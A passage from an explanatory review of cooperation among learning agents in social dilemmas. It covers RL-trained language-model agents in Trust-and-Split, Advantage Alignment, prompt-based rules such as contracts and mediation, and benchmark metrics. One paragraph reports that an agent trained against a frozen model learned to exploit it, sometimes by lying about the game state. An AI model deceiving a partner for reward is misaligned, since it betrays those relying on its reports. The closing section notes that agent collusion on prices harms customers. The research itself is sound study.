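The main objection to changing the game is that someone needs the authority to do it. A company can choose the rewards for all its own warehouse robots, but usually not for another company's trading agents. The designer also has to know the payoffs well enough to set the right tax or degree of sharing, and too little of either may have hardly any effect.

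### Language-model agents

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train large language models from several families in three repeated two-player games, with each agent maximising its own reward. All of the models ended up playing greedily, even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they had started out more cooperative. Having learned from human writing might make large language models start out more cooperative than small networks trained from scratch, but it did not keep these models from learning greedy play.

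One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. In each round, each agent gets a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the hands determine which agent values coins at 10 each and which at 1. The agents exchange messages, then each proposes how many of ten coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Their combined reward is highest if they tell the truth about their hands and give every coin to the agent who values them more, which earns each agent 50 per round on average.

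An agent with the losing hand can gain only 5 by asking for all the coins. If its partner then became greedy for good, both would average 27.5 per round instead of 50. This response, known as grim trigger, would sustain cooperation at any discount factor above about 0.18. The ordinary learners nevertheless told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then tried a method called Advantage Alignment, because the cost of LOLA grows with the square of the number of parameters. The method replaces agent 1's advantage at step $t$, which measures how much better than usual its action turned out, with

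$$A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma\, A_{2,t} \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_{1,k}$$

If agent 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has recently done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this reciprocity.

They trained eight runs of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters for each method. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split:

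| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but a greedy partner cut their reward by about two thirds. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less joint reward but were better protected against greedy partners. A greedy agent earned 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, less than the 41.6 that two Advantage Alignment agents earned together.

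They also froze the trained agents and trained a new one to maximise its own reward against them. The new agent learned to cooperate and found no way to exploit them. Poor learning is unlikely to explain this. When the frozen partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had not trained on the game, a new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, sometimes by lying about which hand had won. This is fairly good evidence that cooperation was close to a best response to agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

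The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family failed. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, so the method, like LOLA, is hard to use in practice when the agents belong to different owners.

Tewolde and colleagues studied changes to the game instead, using prompts and no further training. They tested six language-model agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, in four social dilemmas. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the averages were:

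| Rule added to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the partner's full record | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own past actions only | 0.32 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

A mediator acts for any agent that delegates its choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating to this mediator is never worse than acting alone, and is better when the partner also delegates. Repeating the game offers no such safe choice, because an agent that cooperates first can lose to one that defects.

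In the theory set out by Tewolde and colleagues, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support the cooperative outcome. The large differences in payoffs therefore come from how the models played. Again, the existence of a good equilibrium did not ensure that agents would reach it. In a simulation where more successful models became more common, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any added rule. The simulation only changed the mix of six fixed agents, so it does not show what further training would do.

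Contracts also have limits. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so the players have to accept a contract jointly. Some contracts that rule out wasteful outcomes divide the gains very unequally. Others are impossible because the players have nothing they can transfer without losing some of its value.

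### What the studies measure

Few of these studies measure how far agents are from an equilibrium, and several do not measure how far they are from the best total return either:

| Study | Distance from equilibrium | Distance from the welfare optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering and Wolfpack | No | No |
| Foerster and colleagues | Partly, by comparing three learning rules | Yes, in the repeated dilemma |
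| Leibo and colleagues, Melting Pot | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Only from the best reward ratio tested |
| Piche and colleagues | Partly, by training a new agent against frozen ones | Yes |
| Tewolde and colleagues | No | From full cooperation |
| *Coopetition-Gym v1* | No | In some environments |

Melting Pot sets the worst agent's score in each scenario to 0 and the best agent's to 1. The best agent is often one trained specifically for that scenario, but in Clean Up these specialists did badly because they were selfish. A score of 1 can therefore be well below what cooperating agents could earn. The later Melting Pot contest used a similar scale, and according to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a score above 1 meant only that a team had beaten the best baseline. *M3-BENCH* (2026) evaluates language-model agents by their actions, stated reasons and dialogue. These describe social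 behaviour but don't measure how far the agents fall short of the best outcome.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* comes closest to comparing returns with both an equilibrium and the best cooperative outcome. Its main experiment trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments with individual, partly shared and fully shared rewards, using seven seeds. It reports returns relative to a computed reference, which is an equilibrium in some environments and a cooperative optimum in others. The paper interprets a return above the Nash reference as a sign that agents have found a better equilibrium, but agents can exceed that reference without reaching an equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation gives three times the equilibrium return and is not an equilibrium.

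The platform also includes a test in which one agent halves its cooperation while the others continue as before. The test uses fixed actions instead of the trained policies, so it gave the same result for every algorithm. Replacing those actions with a retrained agent would come much closer to measuring distance from equilibrium.

More seeds would also help. In one environment, adding runs from a ten-seed extension lowered the average returns of four algorithms by 59% to 93%. For two of the four, a statistical test indicated that the runs formed separate high-return and low-return groups.

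### When the rewards are at fault

Many researchers treat mutual defection as a failure of learning, while others attribute low-welfare equilibria to the rewards. The second view is right in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where no better equilibrium exists. A benchmark that marks an algorithm down for reaching mutual defection in that game penalises it for the designer's choice of rewards. Leibo and colleagues took a similar position in 2017, asking what behaviour a given learning rule produces in a given environment without assuming that agents ought to cooperate.

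The argument is weaker for repeated games. In the experiments of Foerster and colleagues and of Piche and colleagues, the folk theorem applies in principle, and a better equilibrium exists for patient agents. Ordinary learners missed it, but other learners reached it with the same rewards. The ordinary learners' shortfall was therefore at least partly due to their algorithms selecting a worse equilibrium.

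The remedy also depends on who owns the agents. If one company owns them all and cares about their total output, giving them conflicting rewards is a design mistake that the company can correct. If they have different owners, each owner may want an agent that defects when defecting brings a higher reward. An algorithm that cooperated in a one-shot dilemma would serve its owner badly, and the owner could replace it. Cooperation between agents with different owners therefore has to come from repeated interaction or from rules that the owners accept.

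A higher total return for the agents can leave people outside the game worse off. Sellers who learn to cooperate by keeping prices high, for example, earn more at their customers' expense. These benchmarks measure total welfare only for the agents playing the game, so a designer has to decide whose welfare should count before treating mutual defection as a failure.
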